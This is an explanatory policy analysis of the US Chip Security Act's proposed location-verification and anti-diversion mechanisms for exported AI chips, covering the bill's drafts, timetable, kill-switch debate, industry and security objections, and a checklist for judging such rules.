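A government that wants these mechanisms on exported chips must specify what they do, by what date, and what happens when one fails. The US Chip Security Act, a detailed attempt at this, would require a first mechanism on exported AI chips within a year, using methods that already work. The Commerce Department would then study stronger ones.

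Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Huizenga's version for the fiscal year 2027 bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 28 June.

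As of 9 December 2026, the Act was close to passing but was not yet law. Senator Tim Scott had agreed to its inclusion in the defence bill the week before, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). On 8 December a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week. The Senate and the president would still have to approve the bill.

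The June amendment sets out the scheme in detail. Negotiators may have changed its wording since, so a company preparing to comply should work from the December bill.

### What counts as a mechanism

The amendment defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism.

- Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site.
- Periodic statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for every chip. Commerce must be satisfied that the chips stay under continuous, secure control, including during repair and disposal.
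- Location checks in which a trusted landmark server pings the chip.
- Any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern. These destinations are countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds.

In the amendment, "attestation" means a promise by the company, not a report that a chip signs with its device key, so an exporter could comply without any hardware-enabled mechanism. Commerce decides which methods to accept and may set different rules for different regions and companies.

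One advantage of accepting audits is that they suit sites whose owners keep chips offline, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, points out. But the Super Micro defendants allegedly fooled auditors with dummy servers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner could prepare for them. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring random visits at short notice.

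The requirement covers data-centre GPUs and similar products. It excludes ordinary processors, gaming cards, and chips that mainly route network traffic. These exclusions spare many harmless products, but a rule on cluster size would have to cover the network equipment too.

The amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to apply the rule to chips inside the United States. Some smuggling starts there, as in the case of Hsu's Texas company, and a smuggler who buys from an American reseller could get chips without a location check. NVIDIA could close this gap by loading the same firmware onto every chip it makes.

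### The timetable

The following dates assume that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026 and that it keeps the June deadlines.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on the mechanisms Commerce plans to propose | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with a first mechanism on exported chips | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
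| First study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement based on that study, if Commerce wants one | 2 years after the study | 31 December 2030 |

The first mechanism must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. This makes it hard for Commerce to delay the first stage until better technology exists, or to require a sealed enclosure that nobody sells. The drawback is that a good technique developed in mid-2027 would probably have to wait for the second stage.

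For the second stage, Commerce must study ways to prevent tampering. The study must cover each method's cost, whether it would slow the chip, and whether it would introduce new vulnerabilities. It must also estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat each method at scale, which is the figure a regulator most needs to judge whether an attack would be worth the expense. Commerce should make the same estimate for the first mechanism before that mechanism has been in use for a year.

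Commerce must repeat the study in each of the next three years. If it identified a stronger mechanism only in the last study, the requirement could arrive as late as the end of 2033. Change would be slow even with the 2030 deadline. If makers met it exactly, the estimates in *Technical Options* imply that older chips would stay useful for frontier development until sometime between autumn 2033 and late 2034.

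### How the text changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Huizenga introduced it that May, was shorter and stricter. Rehman quotes the main provisions of the March 2026 committee text, which falls between the introduced bill and the June amendment.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First mechanism due | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
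| What it must do | Verify location | Verify whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own report recommends |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Exporters must make them | The final rule must require them | The final rule may require them |
| Study of stronger mechanisms due | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| If Commerce finds a suitable stronger mechanism | It must require it | It may require it | It may require it |

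Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which the timing neither confirms nor rules out. A redraft dated 15 July 2025, also titled *Chip Security Act*, already had the one-year deadline, so the change came within about two months of the bill's introduction.

Removing the word "must" matters more than the six-month delay, because the June amendment lets Commerce stop after the first mechanism, and the interim measure could then become permanent. A year is short for writing regulations, consulting the public and testing a mechanism on real machines, and 180 days would have left almost no time for tests.

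The second-stage study also became narrower. The May 2025 bill directed Commerce to examine workload verification and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip functions. The June amendment mentions neither, though Commerce could still study both under a general heading for methods that prevent unauthorised use.

In a change that helps exporters, Commerce's 210-day report would have to include any recommendations for easing export controls on chips with a mechanism. Under the May bill, those recommendations would have come after two years. A chip maker that knows early what it could gain has more reason to cooperate.

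### Reporting on a chip and disabling it

Public argument often treats reporting mechanisms, disabling mechanisms and backdoors as one thing. A reporting mechanism reports where a chip is or what firmware it runs. A disabling mechanism can stop the chip or slow it down. A kill switch does this on command, and geofencing does it when the chip leaves a permitted area. A backdoor is a way into a machine that its owner doesn't know about.

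NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. NVIDIA's own Fleet Intelligence software reports on GPUs but does not disable them, so the company's objection in principle is to disabling them.

| Function | Position in the June 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- |
| Verifying that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern | Required within a year |
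| Reporting failed checks or tampering to the Bureau of Industry and Security | Commerce may require it |
| Kill switches, geofencing and licences that stop a chip | Not ordered, not forbidden |
| A location check that needs physical changes to the chip | Not ordered, not forbidden |
| Protection against tampering | Commerce may require it after the study |

The third row depends on the amendment's exact wording. Nobody may read the Act as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder how a chip works, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Congress therefore isn't ordering a kill switch, but the amendment doesn't stop Commerce from asking for one under its existing export-control powers, which another clause expressly preserves. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that disable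 a chip without due process. Neither the July 2025 redraft nor the June 2026 amendment is that strong.

The same clause covers cybersecurity. In July 2025 it applied to any mechanism that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but by June 2026 the mechanism had to "meaningfully undermine" it, which leaves Commerce to decide how much harm is meaningful.

Offline licensing counts as disabling a chip, even though nobody sends the chip a command, because a chip without a fresh licence stops working. So the Act would not produce the licensing scheme that Petrie designed. Bill Foster, the Act's co-sponsor, originally planned a bill that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported in 2025. He now intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately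 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Owners reasonably fear that the first kind of mechanism will turn into the second. Whoever signs a chip's firmware can add a shutdown function in the next update, and a rule requiring owners to install updates would make it harder to refuse. But NVIDIA already holds that signing key, so it has the technical power to do this even without the Act. Owners have no legal limit on the use of that power. Congress could create one by changing "nothing directs Commerce to require a kill switch" to "Commerce may not require a kill switch without a further Act". Supporters of Foster's new bill would then have to win the argument for a kill switch openly.

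Starting with reports also makes mistakes less harmful. A false report requires an honest owner to explain and perhaps undergo an inspection, while a false shutdown can leave thousands of machines idle. But a report alone leaves a smuggled chip working.

### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) objected three weeks before the committee vote. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association's chief executive, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He added that rushing costly and unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

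The term "on-chip" fits the bill as introduced, which required every exported chip to be "outfitted" with mechanisms that verify its location. It fits the June amendment much less well, because a company could satisfy the amendment with audits.

Foster's account, by contrast, suggests that the requirement is feasible. He recalls NVIDIA's representatives responding to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund provides firmer evidence than his memory of private talks. It quotes NVIDIA as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and reports working prototypes on H100 chips. The Fund is campaigning for the Act, but others can easily check a prototype, and the physics of timing a reply is not in dispute.

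The fairer half of the complaint is that the technology is untested. According to the Fund, trade associations want it validated at global scale before any mandate. The Fund calls this a catch-22, since nobody can test a system at global scale without deploying it. A trial on several thousand machines would avoid that problem. It could measure false alarms and missed diversions in different countries, and there would be time for it in the first year under the Act. The June amendment requires Commerce to consult experts and analyse costs during that year, but it doesn't require a trial. Adding one would answer the association better than Foster's recollection does.

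The industry is also divided. In June 2026, six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Act, according to NBC News. They argued that better verification would bring more sales, faster export approvals and access to new markets. This is plausible if Commerce relaxes export controls in return. The amendment lets Commerce recommend relaxing them but does not guarantee that it will happen.

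Chip makers could still lose sales if foreign competitors offer similar chips without a mechanism. The June amendment offers a narrow remedy. Commerce may waive the requirements if it finds that they burden US competitiveness too heavily and conflict with national security, and that its other export powers have failed to deal with the foreign chips. It must give Congress 30 days' notice and the figures behind the decision.

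### Whether the mechanism becomes a target

Security specialists object that attackers could also find anything added to a chip for the government's benefit. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design for encrypting phone calls. The government would have had access to a spare key for each chip. Only one commercial phone ever included it, and political support collapsed over the dangers of deliberately weakening security.

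The comparison works well for a mechanism that disables chips, because a thief or a hostile insider could misuse the key that signs licences. It works less well for a ping, because the landmark server never receives a key that could decrypt the owner's data or control the chip. Somebody who took over a landmark could mislead the regulator about where chips are, but wouldn't gain access to the owner's model.

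A ping still creates a new target for attackers, because the host needs a program that reads messages from outside, and a bug in that program could let an intruder in. Designers can reduce this risk by having the host open the connection to a short list of landmarks, so that it doesn't have to accept connections from unknown machines. The program should also do nothing except pass the landmark's random number to the chip and return the chip's signature. Unlike a whole GPU driver, a program this small is short enough for an outside reviewer to read in full.

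The register may be the more tempting target. The June amendment would let Commerce record each exported chip's location and current user. Thieves could use the register to choose a warehouse to rob, and a foreign military to choose what to bomb. Rehman wants the register to be compulsory because inspectors under a future treaty would need it. Both concerns are sound, but they conflict. Commerce could limit the damage by storing exact addresses separately from the test results and letting few people see both.

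The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also argues that location checks are easy to fake. That is true of checks that rely on a machine's internet address or on what the machine reports about itself, which is a reason for Commerce not to accept such checks alone. Timed pings are harder to fake, though a copied key still defeats them.

The June amendment addresses this objection less fully in the first stage than in the second. It requires Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops the second-stage requirements. For the first stage, which would affect chips years sooner, it calls only for consultation and alignment with good practice. The duty to prioritize reducing these risks should apply to the first stage too.

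### China's suspicion, and other buyers'

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, using the proposal as evidence for its suspicion before any chip carried the mechanism. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors.

Beijing also opposes the export controls themselves. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's reaction in July 2026 to the plan to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures to the defence bill. Better engineering cannot resolve this objection, because China would object even to an export control that worked perfectly.

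Nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm that its closed firmware contains no hidden function, so a cautious Chinese buyer had reason to worry about backdoors before the Act and will still have reason afterwards. Publishing the code that answers pings would let buyers see what the new part does, but the rest of the firmware would stay closed. Rivals who want proof would need something like the open guarantee processor described earlier, which nobody has finished.

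The suspicion has not ended demand so far. The Chinese universities and institutes in C4ADS's records were buying restricted NVIDIA chips after the regulator's summons. Those chips had no mandatory tracker, though, so their sales don't show how buyers would treat chips with one.

Lost trust could do more damage in countries that can choose other suppliers and have no quarrel with Washington. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have good commercial reasons to verify location, but warns that a government mandate would make American AI technology look as if Washington controlled it. A data-centre owner in India or Brazil might reasonably ask who receives the location reports, and whether a later president could use them to order a shutdown.

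The United States can answer the first question by having an independent body run the landmark servers, as CSET suggests, and by letting laboratories in the buying countries test the mechanism. Answering the second requires a legal limit on kill switches, which the June amendment does not provide. The Act contains no kill switch, as its supporters say, but a foreign buyer who reads the clause closely will see that it doesn't rule one out.

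### Rented chips

The Chip Security Act would not stop a Chinese developer from renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. Under the June amendment, Commerce's initial assessment must look for ways to detect whether someone has illegally accessed or moved a chip, but the first mechanism only has to detect diversion.

Licence rules on remote access regulate the rental itself. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Because shell companies can hide the real customer, an agency enforcing the rule would need ownership and payment records, and perhaps logs of what the customer ran.

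### A checklist for judging a requirement

These questions apply to any rule of this kind, and the June amendment answers some of them better than others.

1. **Which adversary must the mechanism stop?** The amendment names an outcome, diversion to a destination of concern, but not who will be trying to bring it about. A first-stage rule could name a smuggling network that owns the chips and has no laboratory, and state the least that faking a check should cost per chip. It should say plainly that it does not expect to stop a state.
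2. **Who has tested it, and could they make it fail?** Testers should be independent of the chip maker and should secretly move some machines to the wrong place. If they move 300 and the check catches every one, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1 in 100 moves of that kind. Both the misses and the false alarms should be public.
3. **Who holds the keys?** The amendment refers to a "trusted" landmark server without saying who must trust it. A good rule names whoever runs the servers and signs the firmware, and sets out what they must do after a theft. If the mechanism can stop a chip, no single office should be able to authorise that alone.
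4. **What can an owner do after a false alarm?** The final rule must take into account a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, but the amendment sets up no appeal. It also applies a section of the 2018 export-control law that exempts most such decisions from the usual court review. Commerce should set a number of days, let the chip keep running in the meantime, and have somebody other than the operator of the check decide the case.
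5. **When does hardware have to take over?** The amendment has dates for studies but none by which tamper-resistant chips must arrive. A stronger rule would set a test that new chips must pass by a fixed year and leave the design to the makers. Any export permission that a government granted because of the firmware should expire on the same date, so that a maker who misses it loses sales.
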